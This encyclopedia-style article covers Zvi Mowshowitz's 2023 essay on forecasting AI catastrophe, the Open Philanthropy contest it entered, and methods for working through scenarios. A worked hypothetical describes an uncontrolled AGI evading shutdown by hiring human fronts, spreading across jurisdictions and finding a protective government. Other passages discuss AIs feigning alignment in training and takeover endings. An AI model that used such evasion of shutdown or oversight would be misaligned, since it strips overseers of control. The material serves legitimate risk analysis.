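# Zvi Mowshowitz's "To Predict What Happens, Ask What Happens": forecasting AI by working through events

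## The post and the contest it was written for

"To Predict What Happens, Ask What Happens" is an essay by the American blogger Zvi Mowshowitz about forecasting the consequences of advanced artificial intelligence. He published it on 31 May 2023, when researchers and commentators were exchanging estimates of the chance that AI would end in catastrophe, often called "p(doom)". Mowshowitz advises forecasters to work out, event by event, what would happen once very capable AI exists, then decide whether the result counts as a catastrophe, and estimate p(doom) last.

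The capable AI in question is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. The catastrophe follows from loss of control, when humans can no longer direct, correct or shut down the AI systems that matter. The figure is usually a conditional probability, the chance of catastrophe given that AGI arrives, which is what Mowshowitz is concerned with. Someone who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving this century, and catastrophe a 10% chance of following if it does, puts the overall risk from AGI this century at 5%.

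Mowshowitz was a player of the card game Magic, a professional gambler and an equities trader before he began writing publicly about Covid and then AI. The Complex Systems podcast interview *Bet on it* covers his earlier career.

### Why the order of the questions matters

Mowshowitz explains the reasoning behind his advice in a companion piece, *The Crux List* (2023), which consists almost entirely of cruxes, or questions whose answers would change someone's overall conclusion. He writes in the introduction that many of them have the form "how likely is it, under these conditions, that such and such will happen?" People tend to arrive at such questions through hopeful thinking, starting from an ending in which humanity survives and reasoning backwards to what would have to be true for it to occur. He grants that this is useful for finding out where two people disagree. To find out what is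 true, he would rather take a scenario, a concrete sequence of events in which each step follows from the one before, and ask "What happens?"

One question on the list is whether humans could survive in an economy run mostly by AGIs that nobody controls, because the AGIs keep up property rights and the rule of law among themselves and the same rules protect humans. A reader who is asked how likely this is pictures the rules holding, finds the picture coherent, and gives it a respectable probability. If the question is instead what happens, the reader has to start with the AGIs and their growing share of resources, then say what they do next and why they would keep extending the rules to people who can no longer enforce them. The reader may still conclude that the rules protect humans, but only as a consequence of those earlier steps and after considering several other outcomes.

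Mowshowitz describes the error only in people who start from a good outcome and look for a route to it. A person who starts from extinction can make the same error just as easily, and will generally find a vivid route. The advice should therefore apply to frightened forecasters as much as comfortable ones, though Mowshowitz plainly expects it to raise most people's estimates of the risk. He presents it as a diagnosis from long experience of these arguments, and the introduction to *The Crux List* cites no test showing that people who reason forwards forecast better.

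His case for classifying the outcome last has firmer support, because people disagree about what counts as a catastrophe. Mowshowitz points to a Twitter thread in which readers disagreed strongly about most of twenty concrete futures. Is it a catastrophe if humanity never leaves Earth, if a permanent dictatorship takes hold, or if people go extinct slowly, pleasantly and by choice? Two forecasters could expect the same events and still report very different values of p(doom) because they classify the outcomes differently. He would prefer to drop the yes-or-no verdict and ask how good or bad each future is relative to the others. He adds that readers who care only about what happens may skip the first two sections of the list, which deal with classification.

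### Inside view, outside view

Forecasters have older terms for a closely related dispute. A couple who want to know how long their new kitchen will take could list the jobs (a week to strip out the old one, two for plumbing and wiring, two more for cabinets and tiles) and arrive at five weeks. This is an inside view, a forecast from the causes and details of the particular case. Or they could ask the neighbours, learn that most of their kitchens took about ten weeks, and plan for ten. This is an outside view, a forecast from how similar past cases turned out. The neighbours' kitchens are the reference class, the set of past cases that the forecaster treats as similar. The couple could instead have used all the jobs this builder has done, or all renovations of houses as old as theirs. Each class might give a different number, and the method includes no rule for choosing between them.

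Working through events step by step looks like an inside view, and the later argument over Mowshowitz's advice makes most sense in those terms, though placing him in that dispute is an interpretation. When he introduces *The Crux List*, he contrasts hopeful thinking with asking what happens, and does not mention inside or outside views. He also considers past cases, asking whether human precedent for lasting property rights is encouraging and what history shows about less intelligent beings keeping control of more intelligent ones. Both questions call for outside evidence about one step in a sequence of events. He distrusts a general presumption of normality when it replaces working through the sequence. In *Types and Degrees of Alignment* (2023), another of the companion pieces, he urges readers to avoid "normality heuristics" and metaphors and to think hard about concrete details.

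### Four posts in one minute

The essay and three companions are all time-stamped 18:30 UTC on 31 May on LessWrong (2023), a forum for people interested in reasoning and AI risk. The essay is the second shortest of the four, with a reading time of nine minutes.

- *The Crux List*, at 33 minutes, collects the questions on which Mowshowitz was unsure or had seen people disagree with him, and he offers its length as evidence that no single disagreement lies underneath the rest.
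- *Stages of Survival* traces the paths the world could take as AGI approaches and arrives, according to how many such systems exist and how many of them humans control.
- *Types and Degrees of Alignment* takes up a word the other pieces lean on, alignment, the degree to which an AI system's aims and conduct match what people intend or value, and separates the several things people mean by it.

Mowshowitz also had in mind a piece on how hard alignment would be to achieve, but he writes at the end of *Types and Degrees of Alignment* that he ran out of time.

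Mowshowitz writes for readers who already know the debate about AI risk. He uses terms such as "pivotal act" (a drastic step by whoever has the first AGI to stop anyone else building one) without defining them, and he spends little effort arguing that AGI could be dangerous. His advice applies most to people who accept that such systems might seek power and might be able to overcome human resistance, but who still think catastrophe is unlikely. They need to explain how things go well, and reasoning backward from a good outcome makes it easy to produce an explanation. In the spring of 2023, a philanthropic foundation was offering money to anyone who could change informed readers' minds about how likely catastrophe is.

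### The AI Worldviews Contest

The foundation was Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. In *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) invited essays on either the probability that someone develops AGI by 1 January 2043 or the probability that, if AGI arrives by 2070, humanity suffers an existential catastrophe through losing control of it. For the contest, they described AGI as AI that people can train quickly and cheaply to do nearly all economically valuable tasks for about what a human costs or less.

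Open Philanthropy offered six prizes totaling $225,000 and set a deadline of 31 May 2023. It described the contest as the spiritual successor to a competition run by the Future Fund, a grantmaker that had closed by then. The Future Fund had published its own probabilities, along with the probabilities an entrant would have to persuade it to adopt to win. These figures give an idea of the range of opinion that funders in this field took seriously.

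| Proposition | Future Fund's estimate | Lower prize threshold | Upper prize threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| Extinction or drastic loss of humanity's potential through loss of control, given AGI by 2070 | 15% | 7% | 35% |

Under Open Philanthropy's looser terms, an essay could help by shifting a panelist's central estimate, changing the shape of their probability distribution, clarifying a concept or identifying a crux. Jason Schukraft, who organised the contest, told a forum user he hoped it would be "one small push against groupthink" at the foundation. He also advised entrants to aim for around 5,000 words.

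Mowshowitz's essay was very probably a contest entry, though the evidence is circumstantial. He published it on the day of the deadline and complained of running out of time. He opens the companion post, *The Crux List*, with the probability of catastrophe from loss of control given AGI, which is almost exactly the contest's second question, and he organises the piece around cruxes, which the contest asked for. Keeping the essay short and putting the bulky material in the companion post also fits the contest's advice on length. The essay is missing from the tagged list of contest posts on the EA Forum's *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* page, but this is weak evidence against its being an entry, because the list has only nineteen essays and also lacks five of the six eventual winners.

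### The winners, and the complaints

*Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) reported 135 submissions. Mowshowitz's essay was not among the six winners.

One of the two $50,000 first prizes went to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, who argued from interest rates that financial markets do not expect transformative AI within thirty years. The other went to Quintin Pope, who argued that human evolution gives no reason to expect AI to leap suddenly beyond its makers' control. David Wheaton won a second prize of $37,500 for arguing that, by default, the chance of an AI system feigning good behaviour in training while pursuing other aims is below 1%. Zach Freitas-Groff won the other second prize for using reference classes to estimate AI risk, a very different method from Mowshowitz's. The $25,000 third prizes went to Michael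 Cohen, for arguing that AI trained to imitate people is probably safe, and to Alex Bates, for a statistical treatment of uncertainty about each stage on the way to disaster. Open Philanthropy separately gave $75,000 to the organisers of a forecasting tournament on existential risk.

Chris Leong, the first to comment, wrote that the choice of winners suggested Open Philanthropy was now less worried about AI, and asked by how much. Schukraft replied that its staff held a range of opinions and that the winning essays had not, taken together, moved the judges "a ton". The judges had looked for the best challenges to their own view, so it is unsurprising that the winners were more sceptical of AI risk than they were. This is a fair answer, and it limits what anyone can infer from the result, because a judge can reward the best challenge to a belief and still hold that belief. Schukraft had also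 cautioned that the judges did not endorse every conclusion they rewarded and that a different panel might reasonably have picked a different six winners.

Zach Stein-Perlman, another commenter, worried that people would defer to the choices anyway. He thought the reference-class essay was very weak evidence even if its claims were basically right, and that the Bates essay's method was unsound.

The quarrel over Bates was partly about how to average opinions. Bates combined his survey answers with the geometric mean of odds. Suppose three people put a risk at 1%, 10% and 50%. The ordinary average is about 20%. As odds, the same answers are 1 to 99, 1 to 9 and 1 to 1. Multiplying them and taking the cube root gives odds of roughly 0.10, or a probability of about 9%. The method pulls the answer towards the low estimates, and Ted Sanders, himself an entrant, objected that a single answer of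 0% would make the whole result zero. Jaime Sevilla defended the technique on its record in forecasting complex events. He pointed out that the ordinary average has the opposite fault, since one expert in ten who is nearly certain of disaster keeps it from falling much below 10%, however small the other nine think the risk is. Sevilla thought Bates's serious mistake was treating the stages as independent. If one safeguard fails, the next may well be more likely to fail for the same reason, and a forecaster who multiplies the stages as though they were unrelated will get the wrong total.

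The interest-rate essay drew the most criticism. It argued that either markets are badly wrong about AI or transformative AI is not close. Daniel Eth thought it was already obvious, without studying interest rates, that markets were not expecting AGI. Matthew Barnett valued the attempt to derive a precise prediction, but doubted that rates would rise as investors came to expect transformative AI, since enthusiasm for investing could increase the supply of savings and push rates down. Sanders defended the essay, arguing that people with a great deal of money at stake did not believe AGI was near, and that this is some evidence even if they may be mistaken. He also calculated that a 10% chance of capturing 10% of the gains from doubling the world economy for ten years is worth about $10 trillion, and noted that in 2023 the AI companies were neither valued nor spending on anything like that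 scale.

Mowshowitz joined in on 1 October. He had written a rebuttal of the interest-rate essay when it first appeared, still stood by it almost word for word, and could not see why the judges had ranked the essay so highly. His larger complaint was that the opportunity the contest had created would by default go to waste. The judges had not revealed which arguments they found persuasive and which they rejected, so he expected that almost nobody would know what to do with all the work the entrants and judges had put in. As an experiment, he set up a prediction market for each of the six winners on whether he would look back on reviewing that essay as time well spent. He wrote the next day that it had never occurred to him to enter his rebuttal in the contest, and that he regretted not doing so now that the original essay had won.

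## How to work through a scenario

In one of the companion posts, Mowshowitz calls the essay his contest entry and says it concentrates on the questions most likely to change the particular minds he was trying to change. The companion posts contain many more of the questions a forecaster needs to work through a scenario from start to finish. The following steps are a fair reconstruction of a procedure from these posts, which do not set out a numbered one.

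1. Fix a starting situation, including how many AGIs exist and who controls them.
2. List what the AI can do in that situation.
3. Ask what companies, governments and ordinary people would do next.
4. Change the situation accordingly and ask again, until it settles down.
5. Decide whether the result is a catastrophe.

### Setting up the scenario

For the first step, Mowshowitz offers a map of eight situations the world could be in.

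| Situation | What is true in it |
|---|---|
| No model is close | Building an AGI would take a new training run |
| A model is close, and nobody knows it for sure | Comparatively cheap further work would turn an existing model into an AGI, but nobody yet knows how |
| A model is close, and people know what to do | Someone only has to do the remaining work |
| AGI under control | Humans control every AGI that matters |
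| Some AGIs loose | Humans control some of the AGIs that matter and not others |
| Most AGIs loose | Humans control few AGIs but still direct the future |
| AGIs in charge | AGIs direct the future |
| Expansion | AGIs spread into space |

Most of these situations come in three versions, with one such system, a few, or many that lots of people can use. Mowshowitz expects the world to drift down the table and from one system towards many. It can move back up, but this is often much harder. He doubts that the sixth situation could last long, since he sees little reason why AGIs that humans do not control would leave humans in charge.

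A forecaster who skips this step can easily mix up the rows, for example by picturing one AGI in a well-guarded laboratory when thinking about safety and millions of AGIs in offices everywhere when thinking about economic growth.

The second step is to list what the system can do, because people use "AGI" to mean very different things. In the comments on *The Crux List*, one reader had seen it used both for a machine that can reason about many kinds of problem, which GPT-4 arguably already was, and for a machine capable of wiping out humanity. Another proposed a system that could keep improving without further human research. Mowshowitz asks, for instance, what an AGI could earn lawfully by selling services, writing software, trading, or starting businesses and hiring staff. The answer depends on how many other AGIs it competes with. A lone AGI in a world like that of 2023 would find opportunities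 that would already be gone if it had a thousand equally capable competitors.

The list should include what the system cannot do. As long as robotics remains unsolved, an AGI needs people to keep its power stations running, which gives it a reason to look after them.

The third and fourth steps take the most work. In one possible scenario, machines have taken over nearly every job and people live comfortably on a generous welfare state. Somebody still has to pay for the welfare, and its recipients may not have the power to prevent cuts, so this may not be where events end. For Mowshowitz, a good ending must be a stable equilibrium, a state whose internal pressures don't push it into something else, and the world must be able to reach it from where it started.

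*Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, an older essay on how to visualise the future, recommends asking whether a possibility is allowed or prohibited in preference to asking "What will happen?" It argues that the future is hard to predict and that few propositions about it have to be true, so anyone who visualises it should picture more than one way it could go. This advice helps guard against following a single vivid story to its end, but it also allows a great many possibilities, including most of the comforting endings that Mowshowitz distrusts. A forecaster can combine the two approaches by asking what happens at each step and keeping two or three branches open where the answer is unclear.

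### An AGI that nobody controls

Suppose many AGIs exist and people control nearly all of them, but one is running on rented computers with nobody directing it. It is about as capable as a good team of professionals, earns money by selling software, and has broken no law that anyone knows of. How it got there does not matter for the exercise. The questions below come from *The Crux List*, and the answers illustrate how a forecaster might use them.

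Mowshowitz asks when humanity would become "collectively aware" of such a system, and then who "we" are. The first people to notice anything odd would probably be a few employees at the cloud company, who find that the owner of a large account never answers the phone and suspect fraud. If they worked out what they had found, their employer and the model's developer would both have commercial reasons to keep it quiet. Weeks could pass between the first suspicion and the first call to a government.

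Another question is how sure investigators are that the AGI is acting on its own. By now it has hired people, and one of them signs the contracts. Mowshowitz points out that once an uncontrolled AGI is paying or directing humans, outsiders may be unable to prove that the AGI controls the person and not the other way round. Investigators see a small software firm that uses AI heavily, as thousands of others do. They think it more likely than not that nobody controls the AGI. That level of confidence may satisfy a worried official but not a judge.

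A shutdown may depend on whether governments act together. The government of the country where the computers are located orders the company to disconnect them. By then the AGI also has customers and computing capacity in two other countries, where it pays its bills and has broken no laws. One of those governments cooperates and the other asks for evidence. Mowshowitz expects the obstacles to resemble those that make it hard for countries to agree on slowing AI development, and often to be harder to overcome. He considers it highly uncertain that humanity would do whatever it took to shut down an AGI it found loose on the internet, or that it would have the means, though many people assume both. He holds this view even for an AGI that does nothing clever to defend itself.

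Another question is how much damage officials would accept to stop the AGI. Suppose disconnecting every data centre involved would cost $50 billion and would certainly work, and officials see a 20% chance of serious harm if they do nothing. On a simple comparison of expected costs, disconnection is worthwhile if the harm would exceed $250 billion. Officials may still hesitate, because businesses would feel the $50 billion loss immediately and nobody would see the harm it prevented. Disconnection would cost more if other firms had come to depend on the AGI's products. Mowshowitz asks how long people would be willing to shut down the internet if that became necessary, and whether they could do it at all.

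A government might shelter the AGI for the tax revenue or the expertise, and so might a company or people who believe that the AGI has rights. Mowshowitz asks how much AGIs themselves would influence the debate about such rights. The AGI needs only one willing host with enough computers. In this version of events, the reluctant government lets the AGI stay on condition that it works for local firms.

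At this point in the scenario, one AGI is loose, its location is known, and it has a protector. The forecaster then asks again what happens next. Mowshowitz says people might not need to shut it down if they could limit the resources it gathers, perhaps by using the AGIs they control to compete for the same work. He is unsure how much the controlled AGIs would help if they had to follow laws and regulations that the loose one ignored. For the arrangement to last, the uncontrolled share of AGI activity has to stop growing. If that share starts at 1% and uncontrolled systems grow by 50% a year while controlled ones grow by 20%, the two are about equal after 21 years. If both grow at the same rate, the share stays at 1%.

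Changing an early answer changes what happens later. If the cloud company had recognised the AGI on the first day, while it was running in one building and had no employees or customers, a technician could have shut it down without asking any government. In this scenario, the speed of detection matters more than the resolve of governments. Someone who only asked "could we shut it down?" would probably have missed this.

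### How people would behave

Most of the turning points in that story are human decisions. Mowshowitz asks whether people would suddenly unite and do the right thing, and then asks, "Why would you think this would happen?" He also asks how much people would sacrifice to stay in control when faced with pressure from competitors or the promise of "mundane utility", his term for AI's everyday usefulness.

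*Pillars To Convergence*, an essay on the contest's second question, argues that the most likely route to existential catastrophe is that people willingly, even eagerly, surrender control. If so, a forecaster who focuses only on whether an AGI could seize power is examining the wrong step. Mowshowitz considers both routes possible. He notes that even if researchers solve alignment, there is continuous pressure towards loss of control, because some people will give up some control over an AGI to gain an advantage.

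Others will do it by mistake or because it sounds like fun. Mowshowitz mentions the people who had already worked "tirelessly" by May 2023 to free Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. A scenario should allow for this kind of foolishness, because the more people have access to the system, the less plausible it is that nobody would be stupid enough. It should also allow for foolishness in institutions. When Mowshowitz considers warning shots, smaller failures that reveal a larger danger, he asks whether people would change their standard for what counts as one so that they could pretend it had not happened.

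In July 2025 OpenAI gave paying subscribers access to ChatGPT agent, which can browse websites, fill in forms and read the email of users who connect their accounts. It asks for permission before consequential steps such as purchases. For a forecaster, this changes the second step as well as the third, because an AI system doesn't have to acquire access to people's correspondence if they hand it over for convenience. Users can still disconnect their accounts, so they have delegated control rather than lost it. It is harder to say whether they would disconnect a more capable agent that handled half their work.

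In February 2019, by contrast, OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model, but held back the full version because it was concerned about malicious use. Anyone who writes a scenario in which companies release whatever they build, regardless of the dangers they foresee, has to explain this decision. But OpenAI released the full model that November, so while the case is good evidence that a leading company will delay a release, it is weak evidence that one would give up a release for years while rivals carried on.

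Companies can also go back on promises. In February 2026 the AI developer Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. A forecaster who relied on those commitments in 2025 might have written a scenario in which Anthropic pauses, and would have had to revise it a year later. A published commitment is some evidence of what a company intends, but a forecaster should still consider what the company will do when the time comes to honour it.

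Neither company faced an emergency, so the decisions are better evidence about routine behavior than about what people would do once an AGI was visibly out of control. Routine behavior still matters a lot, because it determines how much access AI systems have and how closely anyone is watching them when an emergency begins.

### Counting the endings

The forecaster doesn't need a definition of catastrophe until the fifth step. The table below lists ten imagined endings as an illustration. Under the narrow definition, an ending is a catastrophe if AGIs outside human control kill most of humanity. Under the broad one, it is a catastrophe if humanity permanently loses control of its future to AGIs.

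| Ending | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|
| An uncontrolled AGI kills nearly everyone | Yes | Yes |
| Competing AGIs take the land and energy people need, and most people starve | Yes | Yes |
| A war between uncontrolled AGIs kills most people | Yes | Yes |
| People live well for ever in territory that AGIs set aside for them | No | Yes |
| People leave all decisions to AGIs and die out over centuries, contentedly and by choice | No | Yes |
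| AGIs run everything, and elections continue but change nothing | No | Yes |
| A dictator rules permanently through obedient AGIs | No | No |
| An uncontrolled AGI causes a deep recession before governments shut it down | No | No |
| Countries agree never to build AGI and enforce the agreement | No | No |
| Humans keep control of AGIs and prosper | No | No |

Three of the endings count as catastrophes under the narrow definition, and six under the broad one. If the endings were equally likely, two forecasters who agreed about every event could report a p(doom) of 30% and 60%, and might then argue about alignment when they differed only in their definition of catastrophe. Someone who also counted the dictatorship would get 70%, although that ending is not a loss of control over AGIs, because the dictator still controls them.

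Deciding what counts as loss of control is just as hard, even when the events in a scenario are clear enough. Mowshowitz asks about an AGI that carries out a command whose disastrous consequences its owner did not foresee, and about a war that countries fight to stop anyone losing control of an AGI. He also raises the possibility that AGIs collectively ruin the world through competition even though people could stop any one of them at any time.

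These disagreements are common. In the Twitter thread in *The Crux List*, readers split over most of twenty futures. *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a small survey on the EA Forum, found that about 80% of 21 respondents did not consider disempowerment to be doom. The respondents were few and self-selected, so the percentage is weak evidence of what the wider public thinks, but even among people who cared enough to vote, the minority is too large to ignore.

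*Levels of Doom* describes how the ambiguity undermines arguments. Someone argues that AGI will probably cause extinction, and a critic replies that AGIs would care about people just enough to keep them alive. The reply may be correct, but most of the original argument could still hold, because much of the same reasoning leads to disempowerment. The critic has changed only the last event in the scenario but treats this as refuting the whole argument. *Varieties of Doom* distinguishes seven outcomes that people refer to with one word. Its author complains that this makes people appear to agree about what will happen, and that people who stop believing in one outcome transfer their anxiety to another.

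### Sorting the outcomes first

Another contest entry did the opposite and began with the categories. Its authors wanted to show that catastrophes without loss of control deserved as much attention as those with it. They used predictions from the forecasting site Metaculus and a model of when AGI will arrive to estimate a 26% chance of some AGI-related catastrophe, given AGI by 2070. They then divided the 26% among the kinds of world in which the catastrophe might occur.

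Four distinctions define those worlds: whether competition to build AGI is intense or mild, whether capabilities take off quickly or slowly, whether one system dominates or several coexist, and whether the AGI is aligned. That makes sixteen combinations. The authors gave intense competition a 60% chance, for example, and put the chance of misalignment between 50% and 80%, depending on the other three distinctions. For each combination, they estimated how often the catastrophe would come from loss of control and how often humanity could recover. Their totals follow, with slight differences in places because of rounding.

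| | Loss of control | Other causes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity cannot recover | 5.7% | 6.0% | 11.7% |
| Humanity can recover | 3.3% | 10.9% | 14.3% |
| Total | 9.1% | 16.9% | 26.0% |

The answer to the contest's question, just under 6%, is in the top left corner of the table. The table also shows that loss of control accounts for only about a third of the catastrophes but nearly half of the unrecoverable ones, which a single storyline would probably miss. This is because the authors expect humanity to recover from about 37% of loss-of-control catastrophes and about 64% of the rest. Since the categories have to add up to the total, anyone who raises one figure must lower another or defend a higher total. A forecaster working through one scenario at a time doesn't have this constraint and can easily forget the engineered pandemic while thinking about the runaway AGI.

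The tree's weakness is that every branch assumes a catastrophe has already happened. It can show what sort of catastrophe occurred, but not why events led to one. For that, the model relies on the Metaculus forecasters' 26%, and the authors concede that they do not know how the forecasters arrived at their predictions. The tree also leaves out the cloud company that kept quiet and the government that offered shelter, although either could determine whether a catastrophe happens.

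A commenter made a similar complaint about the other half of the model, that it was unclear how a pandemic made with AI would differ from those that biosecurity programmes already prepare for. An answer would have to describe who makes the pathogen, how it spreads and which existing defence fails. The authors replied that the risk of highly novel strains seemed non-trivial, and acknowledged that they might have done better to speak to a few researchers than to rely so heavily on the literature.

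## Checking the scenario for mistakes

A scenario can read smoothly and still contain a step that doesn't follow from the one before. Many of the remaining questions in *The Crux List* work well as checks because each tends to expose a particular error.

### What "aligned" means at each step

A forecaster may write early on that companies succeed in aligning their AGIs, meaning that the systems follow instructions and refuse plainly harmful requests. Several steps later, the same AGIs run the economy and keep people fed "because they are aligned". Here "aligned" has to mean that the AGIs care about people's welfare, even after years of change and in untested conditions. If the forecaster thinks the first kind of success is 90% likely and the second 20%, the later step wrongly relies on the 90% figure. The forecaster can find this error by replacing "aligned" with a full description of the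 behaviour wherever it occurs and checking whether each step still follows.

Mowshowitz's companion post on alignment lists ten alignment targets to choose from. For example, an AGI could do what its owner says, what the owner meant, or what is best for the owner, and it could do the same for society as a whole. He argues that developers can make at most one target primary because the targets conflict. He also distinguishes six degrees of alignment.

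| Degree | What the AGI does | Mowshowitz's doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile | Behaves roughly as intended in familiar conditions | May break down once the system is smarter than people |
| Friendly | Cares enough about humanity to spend resources on its survival | May not last under competition |
| Human-level | Cares about people about as much as people do | May not last under competition |
| Strict | Follows instructions to the letter | People may dislike the result of almost any instructions |
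| Strawberry | Does a narrow task, such as making two strawberries with identical cells, without disruptive side effects | May not be useful enough to secure a good future |
| Robust | Reliably produces outcomes people value, even in unfamiliar conditions | May not be a coherent idea |

A reader objected in the comments that these categories are of different kinds. "Fragile" refers to an engineering approach and "strict" to something like a mathematical mechanism, while the other four describe behaviour, whatever produces it. The difference matters in a forecast because engineers can combine methods. A filter that blocks any output containing the word "bomb" is easy to evade, but the reader thought that several fragile methods together might make a robust system. The criticism is correct, and a forecaster can address it by recording methods and behaviour separately. Mowshowitz's worry remains,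 since a system smarter than its designers might get past all the combined methods in the same way.

The same reader asked why an AGI could not serve several masters, as people serve their families, employers and countries. It probably could until the masters disagreed about something important. Whoever is writing the scenario then has to specify which of them the AGI obeys.

### Would human-level kindness be enough?

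Many people would settle for an AGI that cared about others as much as a decent person does. Mowshowitz doubts that this would keep humanity safe for long, given how people have treated one another and how much more capable the AGI might be. He asks how much human niceness depends on the quirks of human brains and the conditions in which they evolved, and how much of it would survive competition. It is a mistake for a scenario to assume, without explanation, that AGIs would stay kind for centuries to people who can neither help nor resist them.

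The necessary standard also depends on what the AGI can do. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Joe Carlsmith criticises a central argument of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. His approach to safety is to control both the motivations of AI systems and the options open to them, well enough for people to use the systems' labour. An AGI that can only propose experiments to a laboratory could be safe with motives that would be alarming in one that commanded an army. A forecaster should therefore write down the AGI's options as well as its motives.

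Even if developers know how to align an AGI, its owners have to want to keep it aligned and be able to do so. Mowshowitz asks how much human supervision would slow AGIs down, and how often the supervisors would pay close attention. Suppose one firm has an employee spend twenty minutes reviewing each important decision its AGI makes. The employee can review 24 in an eight-hour day, while a rival's unsupervised AGI makes thousands. The first firm can hire more reviewers, use another AGI to do the checking, or let its employee approve decisions unread. Anyone who expects every firm to maintain close supervision for decades needs to explain what would make firms do it, such as a law, an insurer or fear of an accident.

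### Why would a misaligned AGI keep people alive?

Some hopeful scenarios end with AGIs in charge and people living comfortably beside them. One possible reason given in *The Crux List* is Elon Musk's suggestion that AGIs would find humans interesting. A forecaster should ask whether such a reason would outweigh the other uses AGIs have for the land and energy that people need. AGIs might be able to satisfy their curiosity by keeping only a few thousand humans.

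Pessimists also have to defend a chain of claims. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* concerns AGIs capable of advanced science and engineering. It argues that, without alignment breakthroughs, such systems by default won't value human survival as an end, and that those that don't will want to kill everyone if they can. It adds that early systems will probably be able to do so unless there is a breakthrough in global coordination. It concludes that ruin is very likely if neither breakthrough arrives in time.

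*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* reaches a different ending by changing one assumption. If AIs care even slightly about human welfare, and keeping people alive takes only some matter or computing power, they might keep people alive while taking nearly everything else. The essay compares this with how people treat animals, where the species under pressure are those that take many resources to preserve. The dispute is therefore partly about whether AGIs would care about people a little or not at all.

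Mowshowitz asks how much of the burden of preserving humanity would fall on AGIs early. AGIs with the resources of a solar system could spare the Earth and give up very little. They would give up much more by sparing humanity while they were still competing with people for power stations, or feared that people might build a rival. If AGIs care slightly about people, that may explain how people survive in the long run, but the scenario must also include a reason they survive those first years.

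### Which way surprises push

Events will include something the forecaster left out. That uncertainty alone is not a reason to expect either a good outcome or a disaster. Mowshowitz raises an argument for each: people are still here, which might suggest that things work out, but most possible arrangements of matter contain no people. A surprise usually does the most harm to the plan that needs everything to go right. An unknown difficulty makes failure more likely if engineers must align the first powerful AGI at the first attempt, but it also gives people a better chance of catching an AGI that must carry out a long plan in secret. If all the surprises in a scenario favour the same side, the scenario needs rechecking.

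A missing detail sometimes matters less than it appears to. *Belief in Intelligence* gives the example of a chess game in which the author can't predict Garry Kasparov's individual moves but can predict that Kasparov will win, because the author knows what Kasparov is trying to do and how well he plays. By the same reasoning, being unable to describe how an AGI would defeat humanity is poor evidence that it couldn't. But the chess prediction also relies on the game's fixed rules, and people disagree about what an AGI's goal would be and how capable it would be.

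### Chains and alternative routes

Suppose a catastrophe requires six steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all six is 0.8 to the sixth power, or 26%. If each step has a 90% chance instead, the total about doubles, to 53%. Few people could say with confidence whether a step deserves 80% or 90%.

If there are five independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 10% chance, the chance of avoiding all five is 0.9^5, or about 59%. That leaves about a 41% chance of catastrophe. Someone who examined the routes one at a time might dismiss each as unlikely.

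The same arithmetic applies to survival. If survival requires six steps, with an 80% chance of success at each, the chance of catastrophe is 74%. If humanity has five independent routes to survival, each with a 10% chance of working, the chance of catastrophe is 59%. A forecaster can therefore get a low or high estimate of catastrophe by choosing which outcome to write as a chain of required steps. Forecasters who write out the requirements for both catastrophe and survival will often find that their two estimates don't add up to 100%.

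Yudkowsky calls one misuse of chains the multiple-stage fallacy. The forecaster divides an event into many stages, gives each a modest probability, and multiplies these to get a tiny one. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver described six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump an even chance at each, or about 2% overall. Trump won the nomination. One result can't prove that 2% was wrong, but surviving the early stages would have been evidence of unusual support, so Silver should have given Trump better odds at the later ones.

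Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and each of six steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance if it is hard and a 70% chance if it is easy. Each step then has an average chance of 80%, and multiplying the six averages gives 26% for the whole chain. The correct figure is 32%, the average of 53% in the hard case and 12% in the easy one. Sevilla found this mistake of multiplying averages in Bates's prize-winning essay. Multiplication is sound if each figure is estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened.

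A chain of events can also leave out other ways of reaching the same outcome. In *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith gave a rough estimate of 5% for catastrophe by 2070 through scenarios that satisfy six premises. A commenter objected that he treated this as roughly the whole risk from misaligned, power-seeking AI. One of the premises is that safe systems will be much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to use. If that premise is false, a careless company could still deploy a dangerous system, and the 5% would not include any catastrophe that followed. How much this adds to the risk depends on how likely such carelessness is. Mowshowitz asks more generally whether someone who doubts one particular scenario may assume that things otherwise turn out well.

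*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* treats each route to misalignment separately. Its author recalls that in early 2024 he gave a 5–10% chance that enlarging models trained to predict text would by itself cause catastrophic misalignment, and a 10–15% chance that later training by reward would select for misaligned personas. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one happening is between about 15% and 24%. If they share a cause, they will often occur together and the total will be lower, though never below the 10–15% for the likelier route. The essay's third route, training on long tasks that involve influencing the world, would raise the total.

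### The trouble with a good story

The main objection to scenarios is that details make a story more convincing while making it less probable. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely the Soviet Union was to invade Poland and relations were then to break off. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though the first question covered a break under any circumstances, including after an invasion. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

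The same objection applies to the earlier story of the AGI on rented computers. A reader may find it more believable once it includes a suspicious employee, a front company and a government that wants the tax revenue. But each added detail makes the story less likely, because it rules out futures in which something else happens. The whole story might easily have less than a one in ten thousand chance of coming true.

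People usually defend a scenario as a sample of what could happen. *Forecasting the way I think about it*, by a forecaster at the Forecasting Research Institute, describes estimating the chance of a bad outcome by imagining possible worlds, while accepting that nobody can imagine them all. In a comment on Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI 68 remarkably reasonable reactions*, a reader describes a writer who gave examples to show that certain dangers were possible. Some people mistook them for confident predictions, even though several were mutually exclusive.

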